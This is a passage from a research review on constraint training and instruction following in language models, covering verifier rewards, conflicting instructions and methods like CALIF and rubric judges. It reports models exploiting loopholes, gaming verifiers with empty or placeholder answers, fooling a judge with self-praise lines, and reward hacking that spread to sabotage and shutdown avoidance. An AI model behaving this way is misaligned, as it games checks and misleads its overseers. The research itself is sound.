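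The replies were less consistent. Three of the models often offered feedback to people who only wanted recognition. The table shows how often each model withheld feedback, first by default and then with "steering", which changes the model's internal state as it writes by adding a pattern linked to wanting recognition.

| Model | No unwanted feedback, by default (%) | With steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
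| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93 | 96 |

Kwon takes this as evidence that the models understood the intent but three of them often failed to use it. The probe results support the first half. The steering results are harder to interpret because the same steering also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. In the two Qwen models that often gave unwanted feedback, it cut requested feedback from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. Kwon found that the steering pattern was nearly unrelated to a general tendency to offer feedback, but a model that withholds feedback from someone who asked for it still isn't following what that person meant.

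Changing the prompt had mixed effects. An explicit instruction about the person's intent raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 65% to 93%, while a vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%, perhaps because the model treated it as an invitation to help. This result, though from only one model, fits the reply that people convey their purposes through explicit instructions.

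Kwon also probed the pretrained versions of two of the models, before any instruction tuning, and accuracy was already 99%. The models had therefore learned to recognize this kind of intent from ordinary text, and later training didn't erase it. That is mildly reassuring, since the later training probably included some constraints. But wanting praise is easy to distinguish from wanting criticism, and a probe that scores almost perfectly before and after tuning can't detect a modest loss. The study didn't compare training data, so it can't show why three models gave unwanted feedback. A general habit of offering help would explain it at least as well as constraint training.

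### Taking the loophole

A model can also understand an instruction and exploit its wording to avoid doing what the person meant. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) put models in charge of a stock of objects, such as gold rings. In the system prompt, which comes before the user's first message, they instructed the model to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some". A single ring arguably counts as "some", but almost anyone asking would expect more.

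Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). It generally gave one even when it had 10,000. Yet when Choi and colleagues asked it in a separate multiple-choice test whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it answered correctly every time. In one printed response, the model wrote that "some" is ambiguous and picked the smallest possible number to keep more pencils.

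Gemini 2.0 Flash used the same loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models tended to give more than one object. Claude did exploit a different ambiguity in the rules of a card game. A card that was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'" earned 10 points, and any other card earned 90. Claude held a black, heart-shaped card with an H on it. It first concluded that the card earned 10 points, then grouped the "and" and "or" differently and claimed 90. It exploited this kind of ambiguity more often than the other commercial models did, but far from every time.

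The system prompt instructed the models to keep the objects, which gave them a reason to hand over only one ring. The results show that understanding a person doesn't guarantee cooperation when a competing goal favours a narrower reading, but they don't show that models look for loopholes without such a goal.

A verifier reward might create a similar incentive during training, but this is only an analogy. Choi and colleagues did not train any models on constraints, and the models they tested differ in much more than their constraint data.

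### What users leave unsaid

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, used scenarios on a simulated iPhone to test whether agents meet needs that users don't mention. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can wear one each and listen to a podcast. Both people will hear the full sound only if the agent switches on mono audio. The volume is also skewed to one side, and switching to mono pauses the podcast. To pass, the agent has to connect the AirPods, turn on mono, centre the balance and leave the podcast playing. The user mentions none of these settings, but the agent can look them all up.

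Sixteen models attempted 205 scenarios. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3%, followed by GPT-5 with 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro with 38.5%. Most failures were partial, and GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the separate criteria on average. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores don't describe the best agents of late 2026.

The pass rates are also a poor guide to how often these models missed unstated needs in ordinary use, because the low scores partly result from how the scenarios were written and selected. A language model revised each scenario until a leading model failed it or the revisions reached a set limit. After human review, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios on which at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one got everything right. Some of the models they used for this selection also appear in the results.

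The kinds of failure are more informative. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which a model had met some of the criteria and could have found out what it needed to meet the rest. The models often acted without checking the calendar or existing settings, turned on a main feature without the settings it depended on, or made changes without considering whether they should be temporary. Many of these failures look more like carelessness than misunderstanding. The models also couldn't ask the user questions, as a sensible assistant might have done.

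Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that performance may depend more on what developers emphasize in training than on general ability. GPT-5.1, for example, passed 20.5% of the scenarios, less than half as many as GPT-5. But the study had no information about the two models' training data, so constraint training is one of many possible explanations.

A few of the scenarios come close to testing whether a purpose governs an instruction. For example, someone who turns on Do Not Disturb for a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts. But this concerns the request itself, not an added constraint. A more direct test would keep the constraint the same and vary the reason for it. The 80-word limit, for instance, could be there for a printed card or for an impatient child. If an important safety point would take the answer to 85 words, a model that considers the purpose should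 cut something else to fit the card. For the child, it could reasonably include the point and mention the overrun. Testing models trained with and without added constraints on such pairs would test the fourth step of the argument.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent and context". Under the spec, a model shouldn't simply follow the words if the user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not".

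In one of the document's examples, a developer sets up a model to give recipes and cooking advice, and a user asks it for the latest sports news. The developer never banned other topics, but the model should still steer the conversation back to food because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions.

OpenAI also limits what a model may do to serve a person's purpose. A model may advise a user on a difficult colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative. An agent must stay within the limits it has agreed with the user on its actions and spending, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest, though it can ask for permission. Under this standard, a model should use a person's purpose to interpret instructions, but not to justify overriding a clear limit on its actions. Constraint training could help models respect such limits.

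Constraint training fits less well with another part of the document, which says that if an instruction seems unrelated to the user's goal, the model should take special care over side effects and check before doing anything that could have serious consequences. Training on template constraints rewards a model for going along with such instructions. The conflict is mild for a chatbot, since adding the word "shoulder" to a reply does almost no harm. It could matter more if developers train agents on arbitrary constraints that affect what they do, not just what they write.

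OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes mostly concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's abilities, and none concerns literal and intended meaning. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI still referred to both the letter and the spirit of instructions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, sets a similar standard. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. When it announced the document, Anthropic said that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways, because they can apply rules badly if they follow them too rigidly. The constitution keeps fixed rules for a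 few high-stakes matters.

That reasoning concerns Anthropic's own rules for Claude, not a user's word limit. But if models generalize better from rules that come with reasons, unexplained constraints are a poor way to teach judgement. Both companies are describing aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully meet its own.

### Can gaming a check spread to other behaviour?

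Models trained with IF-RLVR sometimes learn to pass a check while failing the task. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that this habit can spread well beyond the original tasks, although neither used ordinary constraint training.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used SFT to train models on more than a thousand examples of gaming an assessment. The tasks were short and harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The trained models then gamed new kinds of assessment. GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as fantasizing about a dictatorship and trying to avoid being shut down.

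MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar effect with reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sometimes tried to sabotage the researchers' code. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

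That last result suggests that what a model learns from a behaviour depends on whether the instructions permit it. If so, most constraint training should be fairly safe in this respect. When an instruction requires the word "shoulder", a model that includes it is doing as it was told, even if the word is pointless. The reply "config" is closer to cheating, because it leaves out the explanation the person asked for. The IF-RLVR studies measured answer quality and performance on other tasks, but did not test whether their models became more deceptive or less cooperative.

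## What do models do when their instructions conflict?

Conflicting instructions force a model to choose which to follow, whereas a response that satisfies every instruction gives little sign of what the model would have given up first. Two constraints can contradict each other, as when a user wants an email to open with "I hope this message finds you well" and also to open with an apology. A constraint can contradict the request, as when a user wants a letter translated into French but the whole response in English. A user's instruction can also contradict the system prompt, as when a company's system prompt requires its chatbot to write at least ten sentences and a user asks for fewer than five.

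In the third conflict, developers such as OpenAI want the system prompt to take precedence. No such rule covers the first two, where both instructions come from the same person. The model can pick one, try to compromise, or point out the conflict and ask which to follow.

### Why models get no practice

Constraint pipelines remove contradictory combinations before training. Pyatkin and colleagues used a dictionary of conflicts, and IFDecorator dropped instructions that no sampled response satisfied. *ImpRIF* (2026) uses a language model to select constraints that don't contradict one another. This filtering is sensible because a contradictory instruction has no fully correct response to imitate or reward. But models trained on the filtered data get no practice in choosing between conflicting constraints, saying that they conflict, or asking which one matters.

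Leaving contradictory instructions in the training data wouldn't teach a model to point out the contradictions if a verifier supplied the whole reward. Suppose an email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten, and each constraint met earns one point. An email with five sentences earns 1 point, as does an email with ten. A two-sentence reply that points out the contradiction and asks what the person wants earns 0, so training makes that reply less likely. Under an all-or-nothing reward, every response earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the instruction.

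Constraint training may therefore encourage models to answer without mentioning the conflict. This is an inference from how the data and rewards work, and nobody has tested it by comparing models trained with and without constraint data. Other parts of their training, such as ordinary conversations, could teach models to point out contradictions.

### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference, tests whether models can detect conflicting constraints and whether they tell the user. The researchers wrote 100 seed instructions, such as a request for an email to a software developer. GPT-4o expanded each one with six kinds of constraint, covering content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. It then wrote new constraints that each contradicted an existing one. Annotators corrected the results and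 replaced doubtful conflicts, such as one between "the email must be brief" and a limit of 150 to 200 words. Adding one conflict at a time gave 864 contradictory instructions.

The stronger models did well when asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% and GPT-4o scored 84.9%, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. Several small open models did worse than random guessing.

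These scores hide a good many false alarms. On five of the nine conflict types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 88.5%. That is what a model would get if it caught all 100 conflicts and also flagged 26 of the 100 conflict-free instructions:

F1 = 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 26) ≈ 88.5%

The models were much quieter when they simply had to carry out the instruction. This table shows how often each one answered without mentioning any conflict:

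| Model | 1–2 conflicts (%) | 5–6 conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 97 |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best at detecting conflicts but almost never mentioned them to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them most often, but when the instructions contained one or two conflicts, it did so only 45% of the time. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so.

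When a prompt told models to look for conflicts and ask about them, they asked about most conflicts but also asked many needless questions. GPT-4o went from asking about 1% of single-conflict instructions to 96%, but it also asked about 40% of the conflict-free ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same prompt, asked about 82% and 28%, respectively. This is a reason for models not to always ask, because a model that asked whenever it suspected a conflict would interrupt many users unnecessarily.

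*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum et al., 2026) found a similar gap with roles instead of constraints. Five small and mid-sized models each received two opposing roles of equal standing, such as buyer and seller. When asked whether both roles could be satisfied together, they acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time. When given a task to do in both roles, they stated the conflict in 22% of responses and hinted at tension in another 36%. In the buyer–seller case, 48% of responses took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's, so a user could get one-sided advice without knowing it.

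A direct question also prompts a model to look for a conflict. Neither study proves that the models noticed the conflict while answering.

### Which instruction wins

Most of the models tested in *ConInstruct* favoured the later of two conflicting constraints. GPT-4o, for example, met the original constraint 65% of the time when the contradictory one came before it, and 44% of the time when the contradictory one came after it.

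The system prompt matters less than developers intend, at least in older models. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as all capitals and all lowercase. The researchers put one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. The six models, from the GPT-4o generation, met a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the constraints conflicted, the models followed the one in the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of responses and acknowledged the conflict in 0.1% to 20.3%.

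Models that mentioned a conflict didn't always resolve it correctly either. Llama 70B mentioned conflicts most often, but in those responses it followed the user's constraint more often than the system prompt's, which should have taken priority. GPT-4o almost never made that mistake after mentioning a conflict. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training on instruction priorities.

The models were also biased toward certain constraints, and these biases often outweighed the assigned priority. When the user's message contained two conflicting constraints and didn't rank them, all six models tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, to write ten or more sentences rather than fewer than five, and to leave out certain words, such as "awesome", rather than include them. Ordinary text is mostly lowercase and seldom contains "awesome", so some of these biases may reflect how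 people write. Other biases varied by model. Qwen 7B tended to answer in under 50 words, and Llama 8B in more than 300.

Newer models also favor some constraints over others. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 444 sets of constraints that no response could satisfy. In one kind, the response had to avoid a letter but include a word that contains it, such as "telephone" with the letter "e" banned. Depending on the model, 73% to 100% of responses included the required word and 0% to 7% obeyed the letter ban. When a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement to use numbers, the models nearly always followed the ban. They still favored the required word over the letter ban when the prompt contained several other constraints.

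The models don't have a general preference for including things or for leaving them out. They may keep whichever constraint is easier to meet. For example, a model told to include "telephone" and avoid the letter "e" can meet the first instruction with one word, but has to check every word to meet the second. But in a few small tests, models more often solved an ordering puzzle than obeyed the letter ban that contradicted it, even though the puzzle was harder. The programs that scored the responses checked only the constraints, so the results don't show how often models mentioned the contradiction.

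A model that always favors the same kind of instruction can't be right for everyone. If it is told to use the word "telephone" and to avoid the letter "e", someone writing an advertisement for telephones would want it to use the word, but someone playing a game that bans the letter would want it to leave the word out.

### Habits that override a constraint

A constraint can also conflict with how a model usually writes. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against the conventions of fine-tuning data. One asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without separate paragraphs, numbers or bullet points. The instruction doesn't contradict itself, so a model that answers with a bulleted list has followed its habit instead of the person's explicit constraint.

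Here are some of the English scores for two of the eight question types:

| Model | Unusual text formats (%) | Code without comments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 72.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version | 57.9 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 47.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, instruct version | 21.7 | 85.4 |

The instruct version of Qwen3 left out code comments as reliably as GPT-5 but usually failed on text formats, so a general weakness at obeying bans doesn't explain its failures. It ranked 5th on IFEval but 15th on this benchmark, which also includes questions that ask for deliberately wrong answers and multiple-choice questions where every option is wrong, without telling the model so.

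A model trained with IF-RLVR can satisfy the constraint but ignore the request, as when it replies "config". A model that writes a list when lists are banned makes the opposite mistake, answering the request in its usual style but ignoring the constraint. Zhang and colleagues blame this second failure on "cognitive inertia" from SFT, where annotators write tidy, conventional answers. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it. If it is right, training on examples that ban common formats could weaken the habit. They don't claim that their instructions are useful in practice, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test.

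### Should a compliant answer beat a good one?

Even people who design tests of instruction following have found it hard to decide whether compliance or quality should come first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models, which score responses and often supply the reward in training. Its section on precise instruction following has 160 prompts from real users, each with an added IFBench constraint, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence. Each prompt comes with four responses, and the reward model has to give the highest score to the only one that meets the constraint.

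In the vaccination example, which has a limit of 80 words, it is hard to say whether the 13-word non-explanation should rank above the helpful 90-word one. Malik and colleagues wrote that it was not clear in advance whether a poor response that satisfies a constraint is better than a good one that misses it. They avoided the question by taking all four responses to a prompt from the same model, so that quality would be roughly equal. They also removed the strictest word constraints, which had hurt quality most, and checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't spoiled the answer.

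That makes the test fairer, but a high score shows only that a reward model can recognize compliance, not how it would weigh compliance against quality. Even recognizing compliance is hard. The best reward model in the paper's ranking got 66.3% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

IF-RLVR with only a verifier can't leave the question open in this way, because its reward always favours the compliant answer.

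### What practice with conflicts changes

The studies of conflicts and habits above tested models that had already been tuned, so they can't show how much of the models' behaviour comes from constraint-augmented data. Three other studies changed the training data, and their results suggest that training on conflicting instructions alters a model's priorities.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant paper because it started from constraint data made for Tülu 3. Zheng and colleagues note that such datasets normally contain no conflicts. They put the constraint in the system prompt and the request in the user's message, then had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the 7,192 requests to contradict the constraint. In one example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the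 rewritten request asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal without special formatting. The original verifier still supplied the reward, so the model had to follow the system prompt to earn it.

RLVR on these data raised Qwen3 8B's score on conflicts in IHEval, a test of instruction priorities, from 46.5% to 63.5%, and its IFBench score from 31.0% to 38.2%. The newer Qwen3.6 35B had much less to gain. A reminder that the system prompt takes precedence had already raised its score on the conflicts from 71.1% to 91.0%, and training raised it to 92.5%. The main results don't include a model trained only on the half without conflicts, so it's unclear from them how much the conflicts themselves contributed.

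*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately artificial training examples. The system prompt might tell the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user tells it to swap capitals and lowercase in the system prompt. The conflict is between two requests, with no added constraint. After DPO on 9,544 such examples, Qwen3.5 9B kept 34.3 percentage points more of its normal performance when a lower-priority message interfered, as measured across four benchmarks of more realistic tasks. Artificial examples can therefore teach a model a priority that carries over to other situations.

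OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) similarly trained GPT-5 Mini to follow simple constraints, such as including a given word or writing valid JSON, despite lower-priority messages designed to make it break them. The model's score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

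All three studies teach a model whose instruction to follow, but not what to do when one person's constraints contradict each other. The study by Zheng and colleagues also doesn't reward openness, since a model that silently follows the system prompt scores as high as one that explains its choice to the user. To teach models to point out conflicts, developers would also have to discourage them from reporting conflicts that don't exist. The OpenAI dataset does something similar for refusals by including harmless requests that look forbidden and counting a refusal as a failure.

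## Can a model learn constraints and still serve the request?

A model can learn to follow more constraints without answering requests any worse, but so far such models have usually improved less on the constraints than models trained on the verifier alone. A verifier-only reward can score an empty answer as highly as a good one. Researchers have tried adding a second signal, such as a preference score, a judge's verdict or the starting model's own probabilities. They have also tried replacing the fixed verifier with criteria written for each request, and choosing the added constraints more carefully.

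### Adding a preference score

Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model, which scores how good a response is overall. Let *V* be the verifier's reward and *S* the preference score. The combined reward is

- *V* + 1 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is 7 or less
- *V* if the response meets no constraint

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. Suppose a prompt has one constraint and the response meets it, so *V* is 1. If the response scores 8, it earns 1 + 1 = 2. If it scores 5, it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A response that breaks the constraint earns 0, whatever its score.

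The empty answer therefore gets less reward than the good one, but still more than a helpful answer that runs over the limit. In the earlier group of eight responses about vaccination, only the 61-word explanation and the 13-word empty answer stayed within 80 words. With the verifier alone, both had an advantage of +1.73. If the explanation scores above 7 and the empty answer scores below 7, their advantages become +2.56 and +0.28. Training still makes the empty answer slightly more likely, because the other six responses got no reward. Once most responses in the group comply and answer well, the empty answer's reward falls below the group average and training makes it less likely.

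With several constraints, the reward can also favour quality over compliance. If each constraint is worth one point, a good answer earns 1.5 points more for quality than a poor one. A good answer that meets two of three constraints then earns 3 points, more than the 2.5 for a poor answer that meets all three.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
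| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference score prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the model kept only 4.5 of the 19 points that verifier-only training had gained on IFBench. A shorter run may explain part of that shortfall, since this model trained for 1,100 steps rather than the paper's typical 2,000. Pyatkin and colleagues report only one threshold and one bonus size, so other settings may give a better balance.

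### Asking a judge about intent

Guo and colleagues, whose pipeline selects instructions by difficulty, added a judge model called IntentCheck. The response earns a reward only if it passes both tests:

reward = *V* × *I*

*V* is 1 if the response meets every constraint, and *I* is 1 if the judge finds that it fulfills the instruction's intent. The 61-word explanation would earn 1, while the 13-word non-explanation and the 90-word explanation would both earn 0.

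The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, checks whether the response covers what the instruction requires, whether its reasoning is coherent, whether it suits the type of task and whether it is safe. A response that fails any of these checks fails overall.

To measure cheating, Guo and colleagues wrote "trip wires", test instructions that tempt a model to take a known shortcut. A program then looks for four patterns:

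- **Format markers:** copying a placeholder such as "[name]" instead of supplying a name.
- **Lists:** writing dummy entries with no content.
- **Repetition:** reaching a required count with text such as "p p p".
- **Section markers:** copying the markers that should separate sections, without proper content.

The hack rate is the share of these instructions whose responses show at least one of the patterns. The trip wires don't affect the reward, so training can't teach the model to evade them.

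IntentCheck cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The rate peaked at 65.74% when programs alone supplied the reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't solve the problem.

The trip wires detect failures like this one, from a model trained without IntentCheck. The prompt included a passage about sports clubs in Plymouth, asked which British Basketball League team plays there, and required at least two placeholders in square brackets, such as "[author]". The model filled its reply with "[author]", "[team]" and "[city]" and never gave the correct answer, the Plymouth Raiders.

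The trip wires can't detect every kind of neglect. The 13-word non-explanation of vaccination matches none of the four patterns, so a hack rate of 7.60% doesn't mean the model answers the other 92.4% of requests properly.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model had mixed results on other tests. Its average over 12 tests of general ability barely changed, from 66.95 to 67.18. Its score on WildBench, which uses real users' requests, rose from 18.3 to 30.7, but the grader was the same Qwen model that had judged its answers during training, so part of the gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly. On FollowBench, where GPT-4o was the judge, its average rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but its score on content constraints fell from 57.6% to 48.8%.

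IntentCheck also seems to lower IFEval scores, which reached 90.0% without it and 83.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it. Some of that difference is not a real loss, because IFEval gives full marks to empty answers that comply with the constraints.

### What the judge can know

The judge receives the response and the instruction without its hard constraints. For example, "Explain vaccination to a ten-year-old in at most 80 words" would become "Explain vaccination to a ten-year-old". The judge can detect that "Ask a doctor" explains nothing, and probably that a sentence about antigens and lymphocytes won't suit a child. But it can't determine whether the user set the 80-word limit to fit the text on a printed card or because the child loses patience with long texts.

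Hiding the constraints from the judge keeps the grading focused on the request, but it has two drawbacks. If a parent bans the word "needle", a judge that isn't shown the ban can't assess whether "a sharp metal point" defeats its purpose. The judge also can't take a length limit into account, and a strict limit may leave no room for an answer it would rate as complete, so no response could get the reward.

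"Intent" here mostly means the request itself, plus whatever the rest of the message reveals about it. This definition is enough to catch the reply about Plymouth, but not to interpret a constraint in light of its purpose.

### Using the model's own probabilities

A judge takes computing power because it has to read every response. Yoon and colleagues avoid this in CALIF by instead using the starting model, which reinforcement learning usually keeps in memory anyway. They reason that the verifier doesn't measure how likely a response is as an answer to the request alone, which the starting model can estimate.

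For a response of *T* tokens, they calculate the average log-probability per token, given only the request:

ℓ = [log *p*(token 1) + … + log *p*(token *T*)] / *T*

Before training, the starting model writes two reference responses to each prompt. One answers the request with its constraints and has score ℓ₀. The other answers the request without them and has score ℓ₁. The score ℓ₀ is normally lower than ℓ₁ because constraints make the text less typical.

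During training, the reward depends on where a new response falls:

| Score of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | *V* |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | *V* + 0.1 if *V* is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

*V* is the share of constraints that the response meets. A score below ℓ₀ suggests the response answers the request less well than the starting model did under the same constraints, so it gets no bonus. A score above ℓ₁ means the text is more predictable than an ordinary unconstrained answer, which is a warning sign of repetition. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and the reward is *V* up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

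Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.8 for the vaccination request. With invented scores, four responses might earn these rewards:

| Response | Within 80 words? | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61-word explanation | yes | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 13-word non-explanation | yes | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| One sentence repeated six times | yes | −0.3 | 0 |
| 90-word explanation | no | −1.0 | 0 |

A bonus of 0.1 has little effect early in training but can matter much more later. Suppose only two responses in a group of eight comply, one with the bonus and one without, and the rest earn nothing. The two compliant responses then have advantages of +1.84 and +1.62. If all eight comply later in training, four with the bonus and four without, the bonus is the only difference in reward within the group. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now just 0.05, so the advantages become +1 and −1. This probably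 helps explain why CALIF preserved quality at every bonus size Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

Over their five model configurations, the averages were as follows:

| Training | IFBench (%) | Response quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept a little under half of the gain in constraint satisfaction and avoided the loss of quality. On prompts where a model met the constraint only after training, quality fell by 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 for IF-RLVR. When a judge compared the two methods' answers directly, CALIF won 78% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The model that had replied "config" when asked to explain some code now explained it, still without using any word more than five times.

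The improvement also extended to constraints that no program had checked during training. On the three rubric benchmarks, CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in 14.

### Why both limits are needed

The obvious alternative is to reward likelihood directly, without the two limits. Yoon and colleagues tried this with the reward *V* + 0.1 × *e*^ℓ for responses that met at least one constraint. They also removed each limit in turn. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning:

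| Reward | IFBench (%) | Response quality (out of 10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Full CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

The direct bonus led to long, repetitive answers, because text becomes easier to predict once it starts to repeat. Only 18% of the two-token sequences in these answers were distinct, compared with 71% before training. The model was still gaming the reward, but in a different way, and its answers were even worse than with the verifier alone.

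Without the lower limit, very short answers could earn the bonus, and the results were close to those of ordinary IF-RLVR. Without the upper limit, answers grew longer and quality fell by about half a point. Only the full method raised constraint satisfaction without lowering quality. Estimating the limits from eight reference responses instead of one made little difference.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved quality but eliminated almost all of the gain in following constraints, so it could not replace CALIF.

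Judge rewards came much closer. Yoon and colleagues gave the same 0.1 bonus to compliant responses that a judge scored above its average. The judge was either the starting model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model and source of the bonus | IFBench (%) | Response quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B, judging itself | 28.11 | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
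| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, judging itself | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF satisfied more constraints, but training with the larger judge produced higher-rated answers. The quality ratings somewhat favour the judge-trained models, because the training judge and the final rater used the same prompt. Including the rubric benchmarks, CALIF did best on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and 7 of 11 for Qwen3. Its clearest advantage is that it takes less compute, since it needs no judge.

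For Tülu 3, CALIF and the preference score of Pyatkin and colleagues both reached about 30% on IFBench. The two methods protect quality in quite different ways, yet both lost most of the gain from using the verifier alone. This suggests that much of the verifier-only score came from answers that neglected the request.

CALIF relies on likelihood, which is only a rough sign of quality. A bland, evasive answer could be likely enough to get the bonus, while an excellent answer in an unusual form could miss it, especially if the reference response used to set ℓ₀ ignored the constraint and so read like ordinary prose. The method also assumes that the starting model already answers requests well.

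### Replacing the verifier with a rubric

The methods so far add something to a verifier, but a rubric can cover the constraints and the request in one list. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics, along with a training method called RIFL. They argue that preference scores are hard to interpret and easy to game, whereas a rubric breaks an instruction into questions that a judge can answer one at a time.

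One of their rubrics, for a request about hikes in the Ozarks, checks whether the response recommends five to eight hikes there, orders them from shortest to longest, and writes the times in a set format. The first check covers the request itself, so a response can't pass by getting the format right and leaving out the hikes.

RIFL has three parts:

1. **A rubric generator.** Experts wrote rubrics for thousands of prompts, and a copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick learned to imitate them. Its agreement with human rubrics rose from an F1 score of 0.639 to 0.790.
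2. **A trained judge.** Another copy learned from human verdicts on whether responses met each criterion. Its agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.
3. **An all-or-nothing reward.** A response earns 1 if the judge passes every criterion and 0 otherwise.

Training raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. Its score also rose from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, but barely changed on IFEval, from 89.9% to 90.0%. Training with partial credit for each criterion led to a lower AdvancedIF average of 53.6%, but better results on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation.

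A judge can be fooled in ways that a word counter can't. Early in the experiments, the model began adding lines such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers, which fooled the judge. He et al. added two criteria to every rubric: the response must be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They write that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give only examples as evidence, not a measured rate.

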